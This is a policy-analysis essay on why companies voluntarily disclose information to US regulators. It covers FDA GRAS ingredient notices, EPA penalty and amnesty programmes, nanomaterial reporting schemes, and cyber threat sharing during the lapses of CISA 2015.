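FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, an analysis of the likely effects of a new rule, explains that a GRAS ingredient must meet the same safety standard as an approved additive, which is a reasonable certainty of no harm. The data needed to establish its safety must also be public. But if a company doesn't tell the FDA that it has decided an ingredient is GRAS, the agency can't check whether the ingredient meets the standard.

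Since 1998, companies have been able to notify the FDA voluntarily that they consider an ingredient safe and explain why. The FDA replies either that it has no questions or that the notice does not give a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. Before the FDA decides, the company can ask it to stop evaluating the notice. By March 2025 the FDA had accepted 1,309 notices for evaluation.

| Outcome | Human food | Animal food | Total |
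|---|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 924 | 37 | 961 |
| FDA stopped at the company's request | 203 | 28 | 231 |
| FDA found an insufficient basis | 17 | 6 | 23 |
| Still under evaluation | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| Total | 1,234 | 75 | 1,309 |

Companies withdrew ten notices for every one that the FDA rejected. Some may have withdrawn for innocent reasons, such as to gather more data. But a company that expects an objection from the FDA's questions can also withdraw to avoid it, then sell the ingredient based on its own conclusion that it is safe. According to Ronholm and Hansen, the FDA acknowledges that ingredients regularly reach the market after their makers withdraw a notice. The right to withdraw probably encourages companies to file, because it lets them avoid a formal rejection. But it also means that an ingredient can end up in food even after the FDA has identified a problem with it.

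Nobody knows how many ingredients companies have never disclosed. A 2011 study, based on industry interviews and public documents, estimated that there were 1,000 in human food. The FDA treats this as a minimum, assumes a maximum of 3,000 for human and animal food together, and uses the midpoint of 2,000. On that assumption, companies have notified the agency of about 40 percent of all ingredients, disclosed and undisclosed. The share would be 57 percent if 1,000 were undisclosed and 30 percent if 3,000 were.

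These figures leave out another 1,740 flavourings that a panel convened by the Flavor and Extract Manufacturers Association has judged to be GRAS. These are less secret, because the association publishes their names, but it also chose the people who assessed its members' products. A company that decides alone has an even more obvious conflict of interest, since it can use its own staff or pay consultants of its choice. An assessor paid by a company may still do careful work, but the FDA cannot tell careful assessments from poor ones without seeing them.

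The FDA has sometimes learned of a potentially unsafe or unlawful use only after the product was on sale or people had been harmed. Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) notes that the agency's examples include caffeinated alcoholic drinks, tara flour and the herb ashwagandha.

### Why crop developers come forward and ingredient makers often do not

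Market access is the most plausible explanation. A crop developer that skips the FDA risks trouble with grain traders, food companies and foreign governments. An ingredient maker needs to satisfy only the food manufacturers that buy from it, and they may accept its own conclusion that the ingredient is safe. Some ingredient makers do seem to benefit from the FDA's letter, since they have filed more than a thousand notices, but many others evidently manage without it. Foreign companies filed 47 percent of the notices, perhaps because American buyers know them less well and want reassurance.

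Food packaging provides one test of this explanation. Makers of substances that touch food rarely file GRAS notices, because a separate FDA notification process for these substances gives the makers exclusive rights. A successful notification covers only the manufacturer or supplier named in it, so a competitor has to file its own. A GRAS notice gives no such advantage. The makers' preference suggests that the FDA can attract disclosures by offering something valuable in return. The evidence is limited, though, because it compares two ways of notifying the FDA and does not show how many packaging companies never notify the agency at all.

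Some state regulators do not accept a company's own GRAS conclusion for an animal feed ingredient. The FDA thinks there may be fewer undisclosed ingredients in feed for this reason, although it has no count. Among notices no longer under evaluation, companies withdrew or the FDA rejected 48 percent for animal food, compared with 19 percent for human food. State rules could explain the difference if they push feed companies with weak cases to file, since makers of human food with weak cases can choose not to. But the FDA's veterinary centre may also be stricter, or feed ingredients may be harder to assess because they can affect both the animals and the people who eat them.

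Market access is probably only part of the explanation, because engineered crops are also hard to hide. For decades the US Department of Agriculture has controlled field trials of most of them and published its decisions on whether they could be grown freely, so the FDA could notice when a developer had not consulted it. The FDA does not know to ask about a secret food ingredient. Dye described this situation, in which firms with something to hide go undetected among firms with nothing to disclose. There are also few crop developers, while the FDA estimates that about 1,700 companies make GRAS ingredients.

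These explanations are hard to separate because engineered crops differ from food ingredients in all these respects. Gene-edited plants will show whether developers keep consulting when they are under less pressure to do so, though they won't fully separate the explanations. Several countries exempt simple edits from their rules on engineered crops, and the Department of Agriculture has exempted many edited plants from review. A developer that skips the FDA consultation therefore has less to lose and is less likely to attract attention. If participation stays high, habit or reputation must matter more than suggested here.

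### The attempt to end secret GRAS decisions

In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told the FDA to explore a rule against secret GRAS decisions. The agency sent a draft for White House review that December, according to National Law Review's *Proposed Rule Expected to Restrict the Use of Food Ingredients* (2025), and Kennedy announced the proposal on 10 August 2026. Beach (2026) reports in *FDA extends comment period for GRAS proposed rule* that the FDA extended the 9 December comment deadline because food manufacturers wanted more time. Until the agency issues a final rule, companies can still make GRAS decisions in secret.

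Under the proposal, a company would have to notify the FDA of each new use of an ingredient that it had judged to be GRAS, unless an exception applied. It could start selling the ingredient before sending the notice or receiving a reply. If it later withdrew the notice, the FDA would treat the company as if it had never notified the agency. Foods that had been through the engineered-crop consultation would generally be exempt.

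For ingredients already on sale, companies could send a much shorter form within a year of the rule taking effect. Covington says the form must include details such as the ingredient's name, how companies use it in food, and evidence that it was already on the market. The form need not include safety data. Ronholm and Hansen fear that companies will rush ingredients onto the market to qualify for it. According to Covington, only ingredients on sale before the rule takes effect would qualify, and the rule would take effect 60 days after the FDA published the final version. Companies would therefore have little time to rush after publication, but they have known since August 2026 that the rule may be coming.

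The proposal's main weakness is its penalty. A company that failed to notify the FDA could keep selling the ingredient, and the agency would only consider the failure when choosing which ingredients to review, which it cannot do for an ingredient it does not know exists. Companies with good evidence would probably file, as many do now, but those with poor evidence would still have a reason not to. The change to withdrawals has the same weakness, although in those cases the FDA would at least know the name of the ingredient and its maker.

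The FDA has little legal room to go further. In 2016 it said it lacked express authority to require GRAS notices. It now argues that other parts of the food law allow it to require them, and AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026), written by lawyers who advise companies, predicts a court challenge. The FDA accepts that it cannot require approval before sale. Ronholm and Hansen disagree, citing a legal analysis. They also point to press reports that FDA staff doubt they have enough people to handle the extra notices. There could be many if the rule worked, and the FDA would have 180 days to evaluate each one after accepting it, with up to two extensions of 90 days.

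State and federal legislators have proposed stronger measures. New York's legislature passed a bill requiring manufacturers to disclose safety data for ingredients that had bypassed the FDA's review. In August 2026, CSPI (2026), a consumer group, urged the governor to sign it. According to JD Supra's *Reforming GRAS*, the Better Food Disclosure Act in Congress would make notification compulsory. It would also treat a GRAS ingredient as adulterated, and therefore illegal to sell, unless the ingredient met conditions such as appearing on an official list. An ingredient maker that did not notify the FDA would then risk losing its market, as a crop developer already does.

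## Chemical companies and the EPA, with and without a legal duty

A food company that keeps an ingredient secret from the FDA breaks no law and usually loses no sales. For a chemical company, the consequences depend on what it keeps secret. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution and industrial chemicals in the United States, can fine a company for breaking environmental rules or for hiding evidence that a chemical is dangerous, and it offers lower penalties to companies that report themselves. In 2008 the EPA also asked companies what they knew about a new class of materials, but most had no legal duty to answer and few did.

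### A discount for owning up

The EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995 and revised in 2000, reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. According to the EPA, a civil penalty usually has two parts, one for the seriousness of the violation and one to recover the money the company saved by not complying. If a company meets all the policy's conditions, the EPA waives the part for seriousness but can still recover the savings.

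*Trump Administration's EPA Audit Policy* (2025), a guide for companies, lists nine conditions. The company must find the violation through an audit or a similar system, and not through monitoring that the law already requires. It must report the violation within 21 days, and before the government would have found out anyway. It must also correct the violation and prevent a repeat. A company that meets every condition except systematic discovery still gets 75 percent off the first part of the penalty. The EPA also promises not to recommend criminal prosecution of companies that qualify.

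The FAA waives an airline's whole fine, but the EPA can still claim the money a company saved by breaking the rule, and this strongly affects which companies come forward. A company that failed to file a report might owe the $5,000 it saved in staff time, while one that failed to install a filter might owe the $400,000 it has saved so far.

| | Missing report | Missing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Money saved by not complying | $5,000 | $400,000 |
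| Penalty for seriousness | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Total if the EPA finds out | $100,000 | $500,000 |
| Total if the company discloses | $5,000 | $400,000 |
| Disclosure is cheaper if the chance of discovery exceeds | 5% | 80% |

The table leaves out the price of the filter, which the company without one must also buy if it discloses. The policy is therefore likely to bring in many disclosures of late paperwork and relatively few of serious pollution. The EPA could get more disclosures of serious pollution by giving up its claim to a company's savings from delay, but then a company could put off buying a filter for years, disclose, and keep the money.

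In 1998 the EPA asked companies that had used the policy why they had disclosed violations. One respondent in *Audit User's Survey Results Part I* had broken a law that requires companies to report hazardous chemicals at their sites. Federal inspectors had never audited the plant for this, so the company thought it had a good chance of escaping notice. It said it disclosed because it wanted to correct past errors, but that reporting might have cost too much if a reduced fine had not been certain. Companies have a reason to make their motives sound good when answering an agency that can fine them, but this answer suggests that the reduced fine also influenced the decision.

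### Who owns up, and whether they improve

In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose under the Audit Policy if regulators had recently taken one of several kinds of enforcement measure against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported. Both enforcement and immunity seem to have encouraged disclosure. This fits the calculation above, since an inspection raises a company's estimate of the chance of discovery.

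The study can't prove that enforcement caused the disclosures. Regulators tend to inspect facilities they suspect of violations, and those facilities probably have more to disclose. An inspection may also alert managers to a problem they hadn't known about, which they then disclose because they learned of it rather than because they fear enforcement.

A company that reports its own violation may be policing itself well, or it may be confessing to something small so that inspectors leave it alone. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that disclosed. On average this seems to have been justified, because those companies went on to improve both their compliance and their environmental performance.

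In an earlier version of the work, Toffel and Short found that facilities that committed to policing themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, but the evidence for this came from facilities with clean records. They found no sign of improvement among facilities with a history of violations. If that is right, a regulator that relaxes its scrutiny of everyone who discloses is making a mistake about the companies that most need watching, much as the FAA did with Southwest.

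Some of the recorded improvement in compliance could also come from fewer inspections. If a plant commits ten violations a year and each inspection finds two of them, cutting inspections from two a year to one halves the violations on record without changing anything at the plant. The fall in pollution events is harder to explain this way, provided such events come to light without an inspector. But a new manager may have both started the audits and cleaned up the plant, and would have cleaned it up even without disclosure. Comparing disclosers with similar facilities reduces this problem, but researchers can match facilities only on what they can measure.

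A company that discloses under the policy usually also promises to keep auditing itself. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines when companies keep such promises, using industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution. Companies with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement. *Virtue or Else*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, puts the sample at hundreds of facilities and reports Short's view that regulators achieve more by monitoring companies than by warning them.

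This seems slightly at odds with the earlier finding that enforcement produces disclosures. Perhaps a threat can get a company to confess but does not make it care about the promise that comes with the confession, while regular inspections give it a continuing reason to keep that promise. Or regulators may threaten the companies they trust least, which would have broken their promises anyway. The EPA could find out which explanation is right by randomly choosing which of several similar companies to warn and which to inspect.

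### An amnesty for old toxicity studies

The legal duty to disclose is especially strong for evidence that a chemical is dangerous. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company to tell the EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* explains that manufacturers had been slow to disclose such dangers, and gives the example of vinyl chloride, which caused a rare liver cancer in workers.

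By 1991 the EPA believed many companies were not complying. Some had found tumours or birth defects in animals but decided, after weighing all the evidence, that the results did not matter much. In its *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991), the agency said they should have reported the results first and weighed them later. Companies replied that the EPA had changed its interpretation of the law, and that its fines were high enough to discourage anyone from searching old files. The second complaint is a version of Polinsky and Shavell's argument about testing. If a company finds an old study in its archive, it has to admit that the report is years late, but it can say it did not know if it never looks.

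The EPA denied that it had changed its interpretation, but it offered a one-time amnesty. A company could register by 2 May 1991, search its files, and send in everything reportable by late October. It would pay $15,000 for each study of effects in humans and $6,000 for each other study, up to a total of $1 million. The law at the time allowed fines of up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, so a company would pay less per study than the maximum fine for one day, however late the study was. The EPA said it intended to pursue violations by companies that did not take part.

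The cap on a company's total payment mattered more than the price per study. A company with only animal studies reached the $1 million cap with its 167th study and paid nothing for any after that, so 1,000 studies would average $1,000 each. Keeping a study back was risky, because the ordinary fines applied if the company judged it not reportable and the EPA later disagreed. A large company therefore had good reason to send in doubtful studies along with the alarming ones. This is a good way to get companies to hand over old studies, but it leaves the agency to work out which ones are important.

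The first version of the agreement also required companies to accept that each study they submitted counted as a violation of the law, which would have helped anyone suing them. In April 1991 the EPA changed the wording so that a company agreed to pay without admitting or denying a violation, and it gave companies more time. The agency had already set the fines low, so it seems to have concluded that companies were worried about more than the fines.

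The EPA has received more than 20,000 substantial-risk reports since 1977, according to the EPA Alumni Association, which shows that companies send the agency a great deal of unwelcome information when the law requires it. The total does not count studies submitted under the amnesty separately, so it can't be used to judge how well the amnesty worked.

Chemical companies do not send the EPA everything. In 2005 DuPont settled a case about its alleged failure to report risk information, much of it about PFOA, a chemical it used to make Teflon. It agreed to pay $10.25 million in penalties and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects (Nakayama, 2005, *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure*). Some of the evidence was more than twenty years old, including blood tests from 1981 that suggested the chemical passed from pregnant workers to their babies.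 Under the amnesty, DuPont could have handed over those tests and paid a penalty of at most $15,000. The case suggests that companies that withheld studies did risk larger penalties, but that these could take years to arrive because the EPA could not pursue a study it had not heard of.

### Two invitations to report nanomaterials

Nanomaterials are engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). A familiar substance can behave differently at that size. GAO gives the example of gold, which is normally yellow and barely reactive but can be red or black and highly reactive as a nanoparticle. Some carbon nanotubes, tiny hollow cylinders used to strengthen other materials, resemble asbestos fibres, and researchers worried that they might cause similar disease.

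US law did not treat many nanoscale materials as new chemicals. A company must notify the EPA before making a new chemical, but the agency decides whether a chemical is new by its molecular identity and generally ignores particle size. Titanium dioxide was already on the EPA's list, so a company could start making a nanoscale version without notifying the agency. Carbon nanotubes counted as new, so their makers had to notify it. The duty to report a substantial risk applied in both cases, so a company could not lawfully withhold alarming test results. But the EPA lacked basic information, such as who made which materials, how much they made, and how workers handled them.

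In January 2008 the EPA asked companies for information about nanoscale materials through its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which had two parts. In the basic programme, companies would send whatever information they already had within six months, using an optional EPA form. In the in-depth programme, they would work with the agency on new tests. EPA staff contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations, and promoted the programme at more than 30 meetings.

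Before the launch, the EPA estimated that 180 companies would make 240 submissions and that 15 would join the in-depth programme, according to Chemistry World. The EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 16 companies and trade associations had responded by the July deadline and 29 by December. GAO gives a later total of 31 companies and 132 materials. Four companies agreed to take part in new testing.

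Even those four companies had limited freedom to refuse testing. They offered to test carbon nanotubes and one other carbon nanoparticle. The EPA regarded nanotubes as new chemicals, so it could already restrict their production and require tests, as it did for one manufacturer in 2008. A company that expects an order to test its product gives up little by volunteering, and it gets some say in how the testing is done.

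Most of the basic submissions described a material's properties, its uses and how the company protected its workers. Very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment, which the agency needed to judge the risk. The Environmental Defense Fund complained in *EPA's Voluntary Reporting Program Fails to Deliver Data Needed to Determine Safety* (2009) that companies had claimed much of the information as confidential.

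To see what was missing, the EPA compared the submissions with two public databases of nanomaterials. It concluded that companies had left out about 90 percent of the materials that were probably on sale and nearly two-thirds of the underlying chemicals. These figures are rough because one database did not separate research materials from commercial ones, and both included products that this law does not cover, such as cosmetics. The EPA also counted foreign suppliers because Americans might import from them. The true share of missing materials could be well below 90 percent but still a clear majority.

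In its interim report, the EPA called the programme successful so far, because it had learned a lot in less than a year that it would not otherwise have known. But it also wrote that the low response to the in-depth programme suggested that "most companies are not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials." GAO later understood the EPA to have concluded that most companies were unwilling to supply information at all, but the interim report did not go that far.

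Britain had tried the same thing sixteen months earlier, with less success. Defra, the environment ministry, asked companies and researchers for their existing data on nanomaterials to help it decide what controls were needed. It did not ask for new animal tests. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reported that Defra had received six submissions by the following April and believed more were coming. Three more came by that autumn, and the scheme closed in September 2008 with 11, two of them from universities.

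### Why so few companies answered

The American Chemistry Council, the main US trade association for chemical makers, told Chemistry World that companies had held back because they were unsure what they would be committing themselves to. It had also warned the EPA in 2007 that the agency's estimates were too high. The EPA replied that it had calculated a maximum to meet a paperwork rule and had never meant the figure as a target. This is a fair defence against the charge that the programme fell short of its forecast, but it does not explain why most of the materials on the market were missing.

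Another possible explanation is that companies had no data to send, which is probably true of toxicity data in many cases. The field was young, and GAO counted only 128 publications on the safety of nanomaterials in 2005 and 721 in 2009. Small start-ups were doing much of the development and could not easily pay for animal studies. A company without toxicity results can't have been hiding them, and any company that found serious harm already had a duty to report it.

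A lack of toxicity data can explain why the submissions contained little information, but not why most companies submitted nothing. Every manufacturer knows what it makes and roughly how much it sells. The EPA asked for that information too, and would accept a submission with nothing about toxicity in it.

The forms may have put some companies off. *DEFRA Will Publish Revised VRS Guidance* (Bergeson, 2007) reports that a British advisory committee thought so when it reviewed Defra's scheme in 2007, and wanted better guidance to attract more companies and get more useful data from them. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) describes a confidential telephone survey, planned for May to August 2008, in which Defra would offer companies help with their submissions by telephone or in person. Total submissions rose from nine to 11 by the time the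 scheme closed. A few months may have been too short for a fair test of this explanation, but if paperwork had been the main obstacle, personal help should have produced more than two new submissions.

A simpler explanation is that companies had nothing to gain. Neither government offered them anything as useful as the FDA's letter is to crop developers. Officials also couldn't hold a company's silence against it, because they had no complete list of who made nanomaterials. A company that came forward took on some risk. The EPA used what it learned from the programme to identify several makers of nanotubes and similar materials that had failed to file compulsory notices, and told them to file. The agency was right to follow this up, but doing so can't have encouraged other companies to come forward if they were unsure whether they had missed a filing.

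The companies that answered included BASF, Bayer, DuPont and General Electric. Large companies regularly deal with the EPA over other products and have staff who fill in its forms, so taking part was little extra work for them, and the goodwill might be useful. Even so, the Environmental Defense Fund told Chemistry World that many early submissions covered a single material, although most of the companies probably used several. The EPA publicly listed every company that took part, whether it had reported one material or all of them.

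### A pledge without sanctions

The chemical industry had an earlier arrangement with the same weakness. In the late 1980s its trade association adopted Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on health, safety and the environment that every member had to accept. For more than a decade the association did not have outsiders check whether members followed the codes, and it did not punish members that broke them. Responsible Care covers how companies behave rather than what they tell regulators, but it shows how well companies keep a public promise when there is no penalty for breaking it.

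King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic pollution from chemical plants whose owners belonged to Responsible Care with pollution from plants whose owners did not. Companies that polluted more were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than nonmembers, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly. Membership apparently appealed most to companies with a poor reputation to repair, and members that did little could share the credit earned by those that did more.

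As with the Audit Policy studies, companies chose whether to take part, so the comparison can't show that Responsible Care made anyone worse. Dirty plants may be harder to clean up. But it is difficult to read the result as evidence that the pledge worked. The association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which allowed an independent check on whether they were keeping their promise.

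### From an invitation to a rule

In *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, Denison (2009), a scientist at the Environmental Defense Fund, wrote that other governments, including Canada's, had decided to make reporting mandatory after seeing companies largely ignore the voluntary British and American schemes. By then the EPA was also considering mandatory rules.

In 2010 the EPA told GAO that it would propose three rules that December. One would make companies report what they knew about their nanomaterials. Another would treat nanoscale versions of existing chemicals as a significant new use, so companies would have to notify the EPA before making them. The third would require tests of 15 to 20 materials. The EPA sent the new-use rule to the White House for review in November 2010 but never put it into effect, according to GAO. It completed the reporting rule in January 2017, nine years after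 it had first invited companies to report.

The rule on testing was hard to justify for nanomaterials. Before requiring tests, the EPA had to show that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in substantial quantities and that people or the environment were exposed to it. Companies made most nanomaterials in small quantities, and little was known about their risks because so few companies had tested them. The EPA therefore had more difficulty requiring tests from companies that knew less about their products. In 2016, Congress allowed the EPA to order tests in some circumstances without such a finding.

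A legal duty does not guarantee good data either. GAO had warned that a reporting rule would miss many makers of nanomaterials because the law exempts small companies, and the final rule did exempt them. Other companies had to report once on the nanomaterials they already made, and to report new ones before they started making them. But they had to provide only information that they had or could reasonably obtain, which is close to what the EPA had requested in 2008. A company that had never tested the toxicity of its nanomaterials could therefore comply in full without reporting anything about their toxicity.

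## Cyber threat sharing when the US liability shield lapsed

Congress offered companies more protection for sharing warnings about hackers than the EPA had offered for information about their nanomaterials. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits, antitrust claims and, to some extent, their own regulators when they share such warnings. Congress wrote the Act to expire after ten years and did not renew it in time. The protection lapsed for six weeks in 2025 and for a few days in 2026, so it is possible to compare how companies behaved with and without it.

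### What companies share and how the Act protects them

The Act covers cyber threat indicators, meaning information that helps others recognise an attack. Squire Patton Boggs' *DHS Releases Final Guidance on Sharing Cyber Threat Information* (2016) gives two simple examples, the internet address of a malicious computer and the sender's address on a fraudulent email. The legal definition also includes security vulnerabilities and the harm an incident has caused or could cause, according to *Additional Progress Needed to Improve Information Sharing* (2022), by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

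Most indicators describe the attacker, so sharing one is less embarrassing than admitting to missed inspections, as Southwest did. But an indicator can reveal that hackers got into the company's systems and how they did it.

Suppose criminals send a bank's staff an email that installs password-stealing software. The bank tells DHS the sender's email address and the address of the computer that collects the passwords. Under U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024), a court must promptly dismiss any lawsuit against the bank for sharing these addresses. To qualify, the bank must first remove any personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat, such as customer details. If it shares electronically with the government, it must generally use the system DHS runs for this purpose.

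The bank can give the same addresses to rival banks without breaking antitrust law, as long as the banks do not also exchange prices or customer lists. The government must refuse public-records requests for the addresses. Federal, state and local regulators may not use them to take action against the bank's lawful activities, but can draw on them when writing cybersecurity rules.

These protections cover only the sharing, so if the hackers empty customers' accounts, the customers can still sue the bank over its poor security. The restriction on regulators is also narrower than the FAA's promise to pilots, because it protects only lawful activities and pilots often report breaking a rule. The U.S. Code lets the government use indicators to prosecute certain crimes, including fraud, identity theft and espionage.

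No company has to share anything, and none is liable for choosing not to. The U.S. Code also forbids federal agencies to make their own warnings, grants or contracts conditional on a company's sharing. This keeps the scheme voluntary, but it also lets a company receive every warning the government sends out without contributing any.

### A scheme that relied on one contributor at a time

Many companies did that. In 2016 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS with the same initials as the Act, launched a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. A participant signs an agreement and connects a server to its security equipment. It can then send indicators to CISA, which screens them for personal information, removes the name of the source and passes them on to the other participants within moments.

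Lyngaas reported that two years after the launch, only six organisations outside the federal government were using the service to send indicators. The service had 219 non-federal participants in 2018, so fewer than 3% were contributing. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that most of the indicators come from government agencies.

The yearly figures come from DHS OIG's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

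| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1,732,389 |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4,407,831 |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4,584,463 |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12,041,366 |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9,888,099 |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 809,844 |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1,052,596 |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10,281,582 |

Between 2020 and 2022 the number of participants fell from 304 to 135 and the number of indicators fell by 93 percent. The two falls happened at different times, which suggests that the departures do not explain most of the drop in indicators. Participation halved in 2021, when the number of indicators fell by only 18 percent. In 2022 only 15 more participants left, but the number of indicators fell by 92 percent.

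One federal agency caused almost all of the second fall when it stopped sharing because of unspecified security concerns about moving information from its own system. FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reports that the collection reserved for federal agencies shrank from 9,484,158 indicators to 413,834. That accounts for nearly all of the drop in the table.

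The loss of participants is harder to explain. The inspector general blamed the loss on CISA's lack of a strategy to recruit and keep them. According to The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve issues with threat sharing system after watchdog report*, CISA also stopped promoting the service in May 2022 without giving a reason. The pause may have kept new participants away, but it can't have caused the large drop the year before.

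The recovery in 2024 also came from one source, a private cybersecurity platform that joined in March and began passing on indicators from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the collection open to all participants and 83 percent of the federal one. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, which suggests that the total of 10 million counts the same indicators twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.4 or 1.5 million, modestly higher than in 2023.

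The volume of indicators shared is a poor measure of their usefulness. In 2022 the inspector general reported that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. Participants later told CISA that they could handle the quantity but had trouble finding indicators relevant to their industry. The ten participants who answered the inspector general's latest request for feedback found the service useful, but 125 others did not answer.

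The shield was in force throughout these years, so it cannot explain why sharing rose and fell so sharply. The shield may have made other kinds of sharing easier. Ari Schwartz, who runs the industry group Cybersecurity Coalition, said in a speech that before 2015 private sharing groups often spent months, and sometimes years, negotiating over antitrust and privacy. Afterwards, he said, they settled most agreements in days (Friedman 2025, *Cybersecurity Coalition emphasizes info-sharing process enhanced by CISA 2015*). A private group can also insist that its members contribute, which the government cannot do.

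### When the shield was missing

The Act first expired at the end of 30 September 2025. DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) gives the dates of both lapses and the first two extensions. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) gives the latest expiry date.

| Period | Status of the Act |
|---|---|
| 1 October – 12 November 2025 | Lapsed |
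| 12 November 2025 – 30 January 2026 | Extended |
| 31 January – 3 February 2026 | Lapsed |
| 3 February – 30 September 2026 | Extended |
| 1 October – 11 December 2026 | Extended |

Congress let the Act lapse because of disputes over government spending and online speech, which were unrelated to how much companies were sharing. This makes the lapses a better test of whether the shield affected sharing. If Congress had withdrawn the shield because companies had stopped using it, a later drop in sharing would show very little about the shield's effect.

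Supporters of the Act expected serious harm. Senator Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate Homeland Security Committee, said the expiry would leave American networks "exposed, vulnerable and defenseless". Cybersecurity Dive also quoted Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat information. He predicted that some companies would suspend some sharing with the government, and that the rest would continue at a reduced level with more human oversight. He expected sharing between companies to change less, because they had little immediate fear of an antitrust investigation.

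Two weeks into the first lapse, *Cyber threat information-sharing slows as lawyers get involved* (Axios, 2025) cited industry sources who said companies were slowing their sharing of threat information. While the Act was in force, a company's lawyers generally knew that it shared information but did not review each item. After the lapse, security staff were asking the lawyers before sharing. Some large security companies, including CrowdStrike, promised to keep sharing as before. Schwartz said that less information was already being shared, but thought this was unlikely to do harm in October and would become more damaging if the lapse continued into 2026.

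A year later, Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share, or existing ones from sharing more. Daniel supports renewing the Act and would gain nothing by playing down the damage, so his account deserves more weight than the warnings. But the Act was in force for most of the year he was describing. His members had also already chosen to share, and they may be harder to deter than other companies.

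*The Case for Long-Term CISA 2015 Reauthorization* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that wants the Act made permanent, also concludes that sharing slowed but did not collapse. It cites Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, a sharing group for health organisations, who reported that companies were less willing to give information to the federal government. Shortly before the lapse, Weiss had said in *A Looming Deadline* (2025) that Health-ISAC members would keep sharing with one another whether or not Congress renewed the Act. These accounts suggest that the lapse affected sharing with the government more than sharing between companies, as Daniel had predicted.

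All of this is testimony, and neither the government nor the sharing groups appear to have published a count of what companies shared before, during and after either lapse. CISA could presumably produce one, since its service kept running. But a total would mostly reflect what the dominant private platform did, and the number of indicators once fell by 92 percent in a year with no change in the law. A useful count would leave out that platform and show how many companies contributed each week.

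It would also need to measure delay. If criminals change their server's address every two days and lawyers take three days to approve a report, the company still sends the indicator and the count stays the same, but the indicator arrives too late to help anyone.

### Other reasons why sharing may have changed

The federal government shut down on the day the Act first expired, so companies lost the shield just as the shutdown disrupted the work of many officials they dealt with. CISA had also been losing staff. Weiss said in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Cuts Imperil Private Sector Cybersecurity Cooperation* that he was seeing fewer of its people, and that those who remained were participating less. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was issuing fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". A company that gets less from the government has less reason to keep up the relationship,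 with or without a liability shield, so some of the reluctance Weiss noticed may have been a response to the cuts.

Other features of the lapses probably made their effect look smaller than a permanent repeal's would. The Act continues to protect information that companies shared before it expired. Companies also expected Congress to renew it, and in October 2025 Peters introduced a bill that would have protected sharing during the gap. According to *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, published by the law firm Wiley Rein, the February 2026 renewal applied retroactively from 30 September 2025. A company that shared information in October would therefore have been protected, although it could not have counted on this at the time.

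Daniel's distinction between existing and new sharing makes sense if much of the legal cost comes at the start. Suppose a company gains $20,000 a year from belonging to a sharing group. Negotiating the agreement costs $10,000 in lawyers' fees if the Act is in force and $100,000 if not. An existing member has already paid, so it will stay through a lapse unless the added legal risk costs it more than $20,000 a year. A newcomer recovers its costs in six months with the Act and five years without it. If Congress renews the Act for only a few months at a time, the newcomer may prefer to wait.

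The harm from short renewals would then build up slowly, as companies that would have joined stay out. It would also be hard to see, because nobody records which companies decide against joining. The evidence so far is consistent with this, but it is mostly one person's impression. It does at least count against the stronger claim that companies share only because of the shield.

### Senator Paul's condition

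Rand Paul, the Republican who has chaired the Senate Homeland Security Committee during the dispute, has repeatedly blocked a long renewal. He objects to CISA's efforts under President Biden to counter what it considered disinformation, including posts about COVID-19 and the 2020 election, and regards those efforts as a threat to free speech. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal with an amendment making it illegal for the government to try to restrict speech by sending the FBI to social media companies and threatening them.

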